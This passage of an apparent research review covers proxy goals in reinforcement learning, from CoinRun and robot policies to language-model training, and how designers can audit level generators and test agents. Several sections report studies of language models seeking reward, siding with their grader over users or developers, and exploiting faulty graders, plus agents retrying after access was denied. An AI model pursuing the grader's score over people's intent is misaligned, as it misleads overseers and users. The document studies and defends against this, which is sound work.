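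The researchers then adjusted both routes at once, without retraining the model. If v is the movement the model predicts, v_g is the part of it that disappears when the image cannot use the object's name, and v_d is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked, the corrected movement is

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

Over ten tasks with swapped objects, this raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 first reached for the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. No weights changed, so the robot must already have had the skill to complete many of the tasks it had been failing.

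π0 behaves much the same after a swap, but the object's name never drew its attention to the new position, and blocking either route did not help. The count of gripper closes shows that both models chose the wrong place, but not whether they did so for the same reason.

### Telling a wrong target from a clumsy robot

Different failures can produce the same success rate. SmolVLA scored 0% on two groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. In one group, the first object it grasped was never the requested one. In the other, it grasped the requested object first in 88.8% of episodes but still failed, perhaps because it dropped the object or carried it to the wrong place.

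The same doubt applies to more recent scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus episodes overall but in only 58.4% of those with altered layouts. Fei and colleagues retrained a model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success with altered layouts from 68.7% to 77.6%. The model may have learned to look for the object, or it may have become better at gripping objects in awkward positions.

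To separate the two, researchers need to record what the robot went for separately from whether it finished the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses a "grounding rate", the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the requested object at any point. Zhang and colleagues' first-close measure is stricter, because an arm that fumbles about may touch the right object by accident. Both measures require scenes in which the intended target and the likely proxy are well apart. They also require a baseline for chance, like the invisible coin in CoinRun, which researchers can get by removing the object and counting how often the arm still goes to that spot.

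The ablation studies could easily have included such a record. Kadokawa and colleagues' simulator already calculates the distance between the bucket and the obstacle, because the reward depends on it. Reporting that distance for the first scoop would show whether policies trained on fixed soil dig in the wrong place or dig badly in the right one. In the hammer task, noting which object the gripper touched first would have been enough.

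## What stays the same across language-model training tasks

Language models that write code, search the web or operate software also train in generated environments. The model receives a task as text, works on it, sometimes with software tools, and submits a result. A grader, usually a program, turns the result into a reward. Each task is like a level in CoinRun, and anything that all the tasks share is a fixed feature, like the coin's position.

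### Tasks made in bulk

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers make these environments. Practice on real systems is expensive, risky and impossible to repeat exactly, and hand-built environments cover too few situations, so developers automate environment building in one of two ways. In symbolic synthesis, they express the environment as code or other explicit rules, with criteria for checking the result. Early methods started from particular tasks, later ones started from real-world material, and some now generate environments from scratch. In neural synthesis, a neural network replaces the environment and predicts what the agent would see after each action.

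Tasks can differ in topic, difficulty, wording and available tools, but it is harder to tell what they have in common. Li and colleagues list four qualities that developers try to measure in an environment: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world. They find that methods for checking correctness are well established, while the other three need much more research. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that each of a million tasks has a valid answer and still not know whether one habit would earn reward in all of them.

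These are some features to look for:

| What may stay the same | Strategy that would earn reward throughout |
|---|---|
| A program scores the result | Work out what the program checks and satisfy it |
| Every task has an answer in a set format | Always give a definite answer, even if the question has none |
| Tools work, and their descriptions are accurate | Choose tools by their descriptions and trust what they return |
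| The user's suggestions are right | Agree with the user |

Not every row applies to every collection of tasks. The first two rows are easy to overlook because they are part of how the training works. Li and colleagues list correct answers and correct formatting as typical things to reward.

### When tools stop cooperating

Roboticists randomize friction because real floors vary. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to software tools. They point out that the usual tests of tool use assume clear requests, distinct tools and reliable execution. In practice, two servers may offer tools with the same name, or a program with no time limit may wait forever for a reply.

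One paper took 199 tasks from five existing tests and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented software fault or a published study.

| Group | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors; a reworded request or tool description |
| Action | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters |
| Reward | 6 | A misleading description of the right tool; a wrong tool with "Fast" in its name |
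| Transition | 6 | The first call returns a timeout, a refusal or garbled data |

The "reward" group changes the labels that a model uses to choose between similar tools, but not the correct choice or the reward function. Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5% with the observation changes, roughly 30% with the transition changes and roughly 40% with the reward changes. Larger models did not reliably do better.

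The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on altered tasks. They used the code and settings of a published training recipe that rewards choosing the right tool and filling in its parameters correctly. They replaced all of the recipe's roughly 4,000 ordinary examples with altered ones, spread evenly over the 16 types in the first three groups. They left out the transition group because its errors happen only after the model calls a tool, and the recipe uses fixed examples.

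On unaltered tasks, the new model and the model trained with the original recipe scored about the same, at 64.3% and 63.8%. The new model closed about 27% of the gap that the original model had left on tasks with misleading labels. It did the same for transition errors, although its training had included none. Zhou and colleagues suggest that practice with awkward inputs made the model more persistent.

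This directly tests variety, since only the training data changed. But it measured accuracy, and users do not always want an agent to persist. In the transition tests, a model got full credit for trying again with the right tool and none for giving up, even when the error was that access had been denied. A user who had denied access on purpose would probably want the agent to stop. The altered examples also kept the same kind of grader, so this training could not have made the model less inclined to pursue what the grader checks.

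### The goal that no task can rule out

Suppose a model trains only on multiple-choice questions and picks up the habit of choosing the longest option. Adding programming and research tasks makes the habit useless most of the time, so training is less likely to strengthen it. But the strategy of working out what the grader checks and doing it can work in every task, so adding varied tasks may strengthen that strategy while weakening the narrower habit.

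The goal "get the highest score from the grader" fits any collection of language-model training tasks, because the grader's score is the reward. This problem looks worse than the ones in mazes. A designer could add a yellow decoy to a maze to rule out "go to yellow things", but no decoy can separate the score from the reward. If the grader makes a mistake in some task, an agent that pursues the score will even get more reward there than one that does what the designer intended. Using different graders helps only a little, because it can rule out "pass the unit tests" but not "find out what is grading this task and satisfy it".

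Models do not necessarily adopt a goal just because it fits every training task. *Physics of RL* points out that a model could in principle memorize a good action for every situation in training and never represent reward at all. The post uses "reward-seeker" for a model that, across many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. In reply to a comment, the author says that such a model might do perfectly well in an unfamiliar situation by considering what a good grader would reward there. It might also behave very badly, depending on what it believes about grading, and the designer may not know those beliefs.

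### How diversity could tip the balance

*Physics of RL* turns the argument into a toy model. In environment i, the language model reasons about reward with probability p_i. When it does, its expected reward is s_i, the reward-seeking skill. Otherwise its expected reward is ℓ_i, the local skill, which consists of habits that work in that environment. Its overall expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i]=p_i\,s_i+(1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

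Training changes all three quantities. Reward-seeking becomes more common where it earns more reward than the local habits do. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and both can eventually become perfect. Progress in one environment also carries over to others, especially similar ones.

A stripped-down version shows why the number of environments, N, could matter. Assume that the environments are identical, that the tendency to seek reward carries over fully between them and that local skills don't carry over at all. Hold s fixed and suppose that reward-seeking starts out rare but more effective. Following the slope of the expected reward, and treating p as small, gives

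$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx kN\,p^2\,(s-\ell)$$

where k is a learning rate. Meanwhile ℓ rises at a speed that doesn't depend on N, until it catches up with s and the advantage disappears. Let G be the advantage s − ℓ added up over the time before that happens. Integrating from the starting probability p₀ gives

$$\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p}\approx kNG,\qquad\text{so reward-seeking takes over if}\quad N\gtrsim\frac{1}{k\,G\,p_0}$$

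If a model that starts by seeking reward 1% of the time needs 50 environments for reward-seeking to take over, one that starts at 0.1% needs about 500. This relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The fuller model in *Physics of RL* also produces a nearly straight line when reward-seeking transfers well and local skills barely transfer.

The post then simulates up to 10,000 environments with randomly drawn starting skills and learning rates, where transfer between two environments depends on how similar they are. More variety still leads to more reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking is more effective on average than the local skills and transfers at least as well.

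The result depends mostly on those conditions. If local skills carried over and reward-seeking didn't, variety would favour the local skills under the same equations. The model also sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker with it. The author says this last assumption is probably unrealistic and that relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

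One commenter wanted the model to include a cost for learning each skill. If reward-seeking is useful only to a model that already has the local skill, it may not be worth learning, because the model could simply improve the local skill further. The same commenter observed that arithmetic carries over to many tasks too, and isn't reward-seeking. This seems to me*—*

as it did to another reader, who agreed in a reply*—*a good reason not to treat variety as harmful in itself. It favours anything general, including the reasoning skills that designers want.

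### Traits that spread without earning anything

A habit can also become more common without helping to earn reward. When a Soviet geneticist bred foxes only for tameness, the foxes also developed floppy ears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, uses the Price equation, a 1970 formula for how natural selection changes the average level of a trait, to describe the same effect in language models.

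Let s(x, a) measure how strongly a response a to a prompt x shows some trait, such as agreeing with the user. The model's trait level T is the average of s over its prompts and responses. One training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor ω, which is above 1 for responses that become more likely. Probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The change in the trait level is then

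$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Suppose 40% of responses agree with the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of each of these responses by 1.06 and of each other response by 0.96, the share that agrees rises to 42.4%, regardless of why those responses did better. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score changes during training, such as a pattern inside the network. That term is zero for traits visible in the response itself.

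The equation also clarifies the argument about variety. Training changes the model's responses but not which prompts it gets, so ω averages 1 within each kind of task as well. With N equally common kinds of task, the change is therefore an average over them:

$$\Delta T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}_i(\omega,s)$$

If a habit has a covariance of 0.05 in one kind of task out of twenty and zero in the rest, its level rises by 0.0025 in that step. A strategy with a covariance of 0.01 in every kind of task rises by 0.01, four times as much. We can't tell from the formula which strategies have a positive covariance in every kind of task, so we have to measure it.

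### Hints that are sometimes right

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer tested the equation on a small language model that learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. For each condition, they trained three models with different seeds on 1,600 questions each.

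To measure how much a model relied on hints, researchers gave it 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested another.

| Hints correct in training | Models that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
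| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so it makes sense that the habit of following hints appeared only when they were right more often than that. It is more surprising that the habit persisted when half the hints were wrong, because following them then earns full reward on only half the questions, while the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% correctly. In CoinRun, a far smaller share of distinguishing levels greatly reduced the failure.

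The training algorithm may explain the difference. It has the model write eight responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a model always follows the hint, its eight responses are all right or all wrong, so none scores above the average and none is strengthened. A model that adopts the habit early, before it can do the arithmetic, may therefore get stuck with it. Adding more questions with wrong hints wouldn't help such a model unless it sometimes ignored the hints.

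In every condition, the change calculated with the Price equation was within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over seeds. This confirms that the researchers' sampling was accurate but doesn't test the equation, which is true by definition. The equation accounts for a change between two versions of a model but, according to the paper, doesn't forecast later changes. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with reward at the start generally became more active, and those associated with failure became less active, until both levelled off after three to five steps.

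The hint experiment directly tests how one relation in the generator affects what a model learns. Every question was arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't test a mixture of different kinds of task. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, which requires knowing about the trait beforehand.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines which pressures in training make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures, and check it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model supports this prediction, since spreading a fixed budget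 over more environments leaves less practice for each local skill. However, the framework and the toy model are not independent, because van der Weij commented on drafts of *Physics of RL*.

### Does more training make models side with the grader?

On an ordinary task, a model that wants to help the user and a model that wants a high score behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this to the CoinRun agent. Their way of moving the coin is to change what the model believes about its grader:

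1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.
2. They trained each version further on made-up documents, according to which its grader favours one thing and another authority, such as its users or developers, favours something else.
3. They tested which of the two each version sided with.

Later versions sided with the grader more often. All the versions came from the same run and got the same kind of documents, so the most likely cause is the additional reinforcement learning. But Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of training and did not test varied training against uniform training. Their result is what we would expect if the argument about variety is right, and we would also expect it if any long training run had this effect.

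vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models differ in too many ways to say why. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or the model may rarely have reasoned about graders to begin with. In the toy model, any of these could keep reward-seeking from taking over, so the failure to reproduce the effect doesn't count strongly against it. It does show that reinforcement learning with automatic grading doesn't always produce a measurable preference for the grader.

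*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* provides further evidence that models can reason this way. It describes a model that, before alignment training, responded to nearly any prompt with long reasoning about what the environment was really about, especially if the prompt involved reward. This fits the argument, but showing that variety was the cause would require comparison with a similar model from less varied training.

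A model might also seek reward only when it sees signs of grading. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that models follow instructions to the letter when an automatic grader is judging, but pay somewhat more attention to what people mean when a person is judging. If so, models have learned to respond to the presence of an automatic grader, and hiding it could backfire. A developer might remove general information about graders from the training data so that models think about them less. The model would still earn reward for following instructions to the letter, but might no longer connect this habit with graders, and so carry it over to work for people. Puria offers this as a possible scenario, but not the most likely one.

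*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment to test the effect of training on more varied environments. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about the grader helps, and fine-tune a language model so that it sometimes reasons that way. They would train it on each environment separately to measure how much this reasoning helps and how well the advantage carries over. Then they would train copies on larger and larger sets of environments, to see whether having more environments lets reward-seeking take over even when the initial tendency is weaker. Every copy should get the same total amount of training, because the o3 result suggests that longer training could produce the same effect.

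## Checking a generator before training

A designer could have predicted several of the proxy goals described so far without training an agent. CoinRun's code puts the coin at the right-hand end of every level, and the Keys and Chests generator makes twice as many chests as keys. Most regularities of this kind are harmless, so the designer has to find them and then decide which ones matter. The following procedure does this in seven steps:

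1. List every factor that the code sets, including constants and default options.
2. Sample levels, and log where reward occurs and what accompanies it.
3. Measure how well each simple feature predicts reward.
4. Write each strong predictor as a candidate goal.
5. Build or search for levels in which pursuing the candidate goal scores worse than pursuing the intended goal.
6. Estimate how common those levels are in training, and how much reward the candidate goal loses in them.
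7. Vary the feature, add decoys, or record the feature as accepted and say why.

Most of the later steps come from published experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a proxy goal as a reward function and varied the share of distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues built levels that separate two goals, and Brown and Young trained agents with decoys. Listing, logging and measuring apply ordinary methods of auditing software and data to levels. The order of the steps and the record of accepted features are a synthesis, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

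### What the code sets

A generator's options don't reliably show what it varies. The documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, lists options for the Procgen games. By default, the games draw backgrounds, use all their visual themes and don't paint the player's velocity onto the picture. No option changes the coin's position in CoinRun. A rule in the game's source code sets that position, and a designer who read only the options would miss it.

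Default values belong on the list because they can change what an agent has to learn. An earlier version of CoinRun painted the agent's velocity onto the picture, and Cobbe and colleagues say that the game became significantly harder without it.

Even a generator with a huge number of possible levels can allow the same proxy goal in all of them. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes generators for four games, each with about 10⁸ possible levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. The generator for Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, puts the player in the lowest empty row and the goal in the highest row, so "head for the top" is a candidate proxy goal in every level.

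### Random seeds and separate controls

The type of generator determines how far a designer can get with this procedure. Kirk and colleagues distinguish seed-only generators, such as Procgen's, where the researcher can choose only the random seed, from controllable generators, which take factors such as a colour scheme or a friction coefficient as inputs. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 used seeds to generate levels, and many of those also had some separate controls.

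With a seed-only generator, experimenters can usefully vary only the number of training levels. To measure the effect of a single factor, they have to label the generated levels or take the generator's code apart, and setting that factor to a chosen value often takes still more work. A designer can therefore sample and log levels from a seed-only generator but may be unable to build a level that separates two goals, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, which no seed produces.

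Shah and colleagues had to modify the game for their CoinRun experiments because it fixed the coin's horizontal position. They added a setting for that position, as a percentage of the level's length, and dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid.

Kirk and colleagues give two examples of the mixture they recommend. In Obstacle Tower, a program generates the layout of each level while the researcher controls its appearance. In MiniHack, the researcher can use a special language to describe all of a level, or only part of it and let the generator fill in the rest. A designer using MiniHack could fix the position of the goal and randomize everything else, then randomize the goal's position and fix everything else.

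### Writing down what may vary

A generator's rules are easier to check if they are separate from the code that builds the levels. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026), an expert designs one environment, then lists the changes a program may make to it and the constraints every variant must satisfy. The program produces a varied family of environments with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best. The program undoes any change that breaks a constraint.

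In their example, a fire engine has to cross a burning forest laid out as a 4 by 4 grid. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 point for its first visit to a water source. One permitted change turns a burning square into road. In every variant, the constraints keep the start in the top left corner, the goal in the bottom right corner and the water in its original place.

Anyone who reads those constraints can see that "drive to the bottom right corner" fits the whole family. The same fact about CoinRun is harder to find because it is in the game's source code. Liu and David wanted to train agents on progressively harder forests and did not look for proxy goals, but their method also allows constraints on the whole family. A designer could use one to require that the goal be outside that corner in, say, a fifth of the variants.

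The constraints do not list everything that stays the same. If no permitted change affects the size of the forest, its size is fixed even though no constraint mentions it. The designer also has to read the list of permitted changes and work out which features none of them affect.

### A worked example

A generator like CoinRun's might make levels 60 squares wide and randomize the platforms, crates and monsters. The player always starts at the far left, and the coin is always in the last square before the end wall. The designer could sample levels, have a simple script play them, and log what the player is doing whenever it receives reward.

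Two measurements are useful for each feature. One is how often the feature is present when reward arrives, and the other is how often reward arrives when the feature is present. In this imaginary generator, they might come out as follows:

| What the player does | Why it accompanies reward | Present when reward arrives | Brings reward when present | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the coin | Intended goal | 100% | 100% | Keep |
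| Reaches the end of the level | The coin is always there | 100% | 100% | Vary the coin's position |
| Gets further right than before | The player starts on the left and the coin is on the right | 100% | About 2% | Vary the coin's position |
| Touches something yellow | Only the coin is yellow | 100% | 100% | Add yellow decoys |
| Touches a coin drawn in the usual style | There is only one style | 100% | 100% | Accept, because the game has no other coins |
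| Stands beside a crate | Chance | 6% | 1% | No action |

An agent that always moved as far right as possible would earn full reward, and "move right" best described the real CoinRun agents. In the third row, however, moving right looks like a poor predictor of reward, because the player reaches a new column nearly 60 times in a level but gets the reward only once. The log should therefore include quantities an agent could try to increase, such as distance travelled or keys held, as well as what is present at the moment of reward. A log of those moments alone would not include picking up a key in Keys and Chests, which never brings immediate reward.

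The designer next writes each candidate goal as a reward function. For the goal of reaching the end of the level, this could be 10 points for reaching the last column. For Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a proxy goal that gives 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. They never trained an agent on it. They note that it fits the ordinary levels only approximately, because an agent pursuing it would collect keys somewhat earlier than is best. A designer who kept only candidates with a perfect score would therefore have discarded it.

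The designer can also test a written-out candidate reward by training a separate agent on it, or writing a script that pursues it, and scoring the result on the real reward. If that agent or script earns almost as much as an agent trained on the real reward, the generator's levels give an agent little reason to prefer the intended goal over the candidate.

To separate the candidates, the designer moves the coin and leaves the rest of the level unchanged. Some altered levels will not separate them, since Armstrong and colleagues' script for moving right still got about half of the moved coins. The designer can run such a script on the altered levels to find the ones it fails, then check that a good player could have got the coin in those.

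The original generator never moves the coin, so its share of distinguishing levels is exactly zero. If the designer now moves the coin in 2% of levels, about 1% of levels become distinguishing. The average cost of pursuing the proxy goal is

$$\text{average loss}=\alpha\times\text{loss per distinguishing level}$$

where α is the share of distinguishing levels. Here it is 1% of 10 points, or 0.1 points per level. The share alone can mislead. If half of all mazes have the cheese slightly away from the corner, and a mouse that heads for the corner first loses 0.1 points in each, the average loss is only 0.05 points.

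No single value for the share or the loss is generally safe, because the games in the earlier experiments needed very different shares. The simplest choice is to randomize the coin's position in every level, since where it is makes no difference to what the designer wants.

After each repair, the designer should sample and measure again, because the repair adds a new rule to the generator. For instance, if the program drops each coin until it lands, coins always rest on something solid. If it puts all the yellow decoys on crates, the agent can learn to avoid yellow things on crates and still go to yellow things elsewhere.

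### Strong predictors that agents ignore

A feature that predicts reward perfectly may still not become a proxy goal. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted such features while training a language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag, to every question of one kind, so the cue identified the type of question perfectly.

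They then tested the model on pairs of questions that were identical except for the cue. After training with a tag that looked like a web index number on the factual questions, the model ran a needless search on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. After training with code-related tags on the mathematics problems, adding those tags to factual questions raised the needless use of Python by at most about 5 percentage points, and models trained without the tags showed similar differences.

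Yang and colleagues think the model picked up a cue only for a tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but hardly changed on the mathematics. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-related tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by no more than 3.5 points. So an audit can list candidate goals, but the strength of each correlation is not enough to tell which of them an agent will adopt. An agent may also become more likely to adopt a candidate goal as it gets better at the skill that goal depends on.

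### How many levels to sample

If a share α of levels is distinguishing, the probability that n independently sampled levels include at least one is

$$P=1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

| Share of distinguishing levels | Chance of at least one in 1,000 samples | Chance of at least one in 3,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | 2,995 |
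| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 3% | About 300,000 |

If a fraction α of a generator's levels are distinguishing, a designer needs about 3/α samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A designer who finds none in 3,000 samples can therefore be fairly confident that they make up less than about 1 in 1,000 of the generator's levels, but has to check the code to know whether it can produce any at all. This matters for methods that choose levels by regret, because they can make use of rare levels only if the generator can produce them.

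Estimating the share of distinguishing levels takes many more samples than finding one such level. To estimate the share with a typical error of about 10% of its value, the designer needs roughly 100 distinguishing levels, or about 100,000 samples if the share is 1 in 1,000. This is feasible if a script can recognize distinguishing levels, but not if a person has to look at each sample. With a controllable generator, the designer can often calculate the share from the generator's rules instead.

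### Correlations that the agent creates

Even a complete description of the generator leaves out some of the correlations an agent can learn from. Once an agent settles into a routine, it sees only a small part of each level, and features that the generator varies independently may always occur together in that part. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows which goal is rewarded, and the agent can remember it. The agent gets 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 point for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points at every step.

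At first the agent has to remember the signal all the way to the goal. Then it learns to go up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one. After that, it can tell from its position which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal. To test for this, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that relies on its position will then head for the wrong goal.

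The generator draws the signal at random, and either signal can go with any position. A designer who logged levels with a randomly moving player would find no link between position and signal, because the agent's own policy creates it. Suau and colleagues define the problem with an inequality:

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\;\neq\;R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

Φ(s) is the part of the situation s that the agent still takes into account, and a is its action. The left side is the reward when the agent's usual behaviour, π, has led to that situation. The right side is the reward when something outside the agent puts it there. In the maze, an agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always gets 1 point. If someone places the agent at the green goal instead, it may gain or lose a point, depending on the signal. The full definition also covers cases where the difference is in what happens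 next rather than in the reward.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms in three small grid environments. PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent episodes, at first improved in both the original and altered versions of the environments, but its score in the altered versions fell as it settled on one route. DQN, which also learns from a store of older episodes, did well in both versions. In the maze, DQN did so when the store contained 100,000 experiences but not when it contained only the latest 10,000.

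Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the maze. Random actions were not enough in another environment, where the agent has to pick up a key and then open a door at the far end of a corridor. The agent always started at the key's end, so it learned to assume it had the key whenever it was near the door. An audit of the code would have found this fixed starting position, but not the link between position and signal in the maze.

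*Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on policy confounding, distinguishes it from failures in environments with new rewards, appearances or dynamics. Under policy confounding, the agent fails when it takes a different route through the same environment. A designer can look for such links by repeating the measurements on episodes the agent plays at several stages of training. Suau and colleagues did not study how often policy confounding occurs in realistic environments.

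### Features that nobody lists

A designer can measure only features that somebody has thought of. Few people would have listed brightness in the image's green channel, the feature that mattered in the yellow-line experiments. Agents can also rely on features that aren't objects in the level. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents used timers, their own posture or their previous actions to work out what to do next.

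In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle is a feature of this kind, because it follows the ball and is nearly always at the same height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) describes an agent that reached the maximum score but moved the wrong way when the opponent was hidden. It had been using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. A map of which parts of the picture influenced the agent had suggested that it understood the game.

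Combinations of factors are a separate difficulty, because ten factors with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations. Muratore and colleagues note that the time needed to evaluate a policy over randomized simulators grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they recommend starting with a small set of essential ones. This is sensible advice for friction and mass, but every parameter left out stays fixed, so the designer should add it to the list of fixed features.

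Checking pairs takes far fewer levels. The same ten factors have only 1,125 pairs of values, and 1,000 random levels would almost certainly include all of them if the factors varied independently and each value were equally likely. A missing pair therefore suggests that the factors are not independent or that some values are rare. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Each factor covers its whole range, but the agent never trains with both below 1. Checking each factor separately would not reveal this gap. Checking pairs would still miss patterns that appear only across three or more factors.

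### Tools that automate part of the work

Dillies and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for automatically detecting and correcting spurious correlations were still underexplored. Their tool, COMET, infers a game's rules from its internal memory. It records the memory while someone plays, searches for equations that predict how each object moves, and uses a language model to label the variables. This could help a designer list a generator's factors when the code is unavailable or hard to read.

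In Pong, COMET correctly found the variables for the ball's speed but wrongly inferred that the opponent's paddle takes its speed from the ball. The paddle actually moves up or down depending on where the ball is, but the wrong rule was simpler and nearly always gave the right answer. The same correlation that misled the agents also misled the tool. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the paddle's rule changes with it. They made such changes by hand to check their results and planned to automate them.

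Interventions are easier when the source code can be edited. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change an object's position, appearance or rules in a few lines of code. They trained agents on 15 of the original games and tested them on altered versions. Scores usually fell, even when the change made the game simpler. A lower score shows that the agent depended on whatever changed, but not that it pursued the wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, which makes the comparison ambiguous.

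Two language-model agents checked whether the new games matched the originals. One wrote a specification from the games' manuals and documentation, and the other searched the code for missing or extra rules. People then reviewed the code and played both versions. The same method could compare a level generator with a description of what the designer meant to vary. For example, if the description said that the coin may be anywhere, the agent should flag code that always puts it at the end. But the agent would have no basis for flagging this if the description didn't mention the coin's position.

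Before any training, a designer can also check the environment's rules to see whether any action takes two different states to the same next state. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), agents had to keep track of a hidden state. They rarely learned it in environments where no action did this, such as a counter that starts again at zero after reaching its maximum, even though their networks could have represented the state. An agent trained in such an environment may settle for a shortcut, but the check doesn't show which one.

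Most automatic tools for language-model tasks look for ways to earn reward without doing the work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a system in which agents play the roles of hacker, fixer and solver. The system found that 323 of 1,968 tasks could be exploited, and a language-model judge and a manual check of 49 environments confirmed this. The paper itself confirms exploits on one set of tasks by running them. This seems safer than relying on a judge, since the paper cites one that identified malicious code changes with only 55.4% accuracy. But these tools look for faulty rewards, so they would find nothing wrong with CoinRun, where the agent gets its reward only by touching the coin.

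*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports audits before and throughout a training run. Its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. In one coding environment, for example, the project's version history contained the correct solution. They found that training tested the environments most thoroughly, as increasingly capable agents tried to maximize reward, and they searched records of the agents' attempts for faults. A designer looking for proxy goals could use the same records to see which features have come to accompany reward since the first audit.

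## Testing a trained agent for proxy goals

An audit of the generator gives the designer a list of goals that an agent might learn. The designer then has to test the agent to find out which of them it learned. The simplest test is to change one feature of a level, keep the rest the same, and record what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin and the cheese.

The best altered levels are those in which an agent with the proxy goal almost always fails. If such an agent still earns the reward by accident in a share q of altered levels, its chance of passing n in a row is qⁿ. Armstrong and colleagues' script for moving right got the coin 55.5% of the time in CoinRun levels with the coin moved at random, so it would pass five levels in a row about 5% of the time. If the tester uses only levels that the script fails, q is close to zero and a few levels are enough.

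### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) designed a type of agent whose decisions people can read, which is how they noticed the reliance on the opponent's paddle mentioned earlier. The agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them such as distance and speed, and picks a move with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

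To measure how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, the researchers ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and ball every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball.

To check the explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks fell to about the level of random play. The researchers then trained readable agents without the opponent in their list of objects, and these agents could play both versions. Tracking the ball alone was therefore enough to play well, but the original training did little to encourage this.

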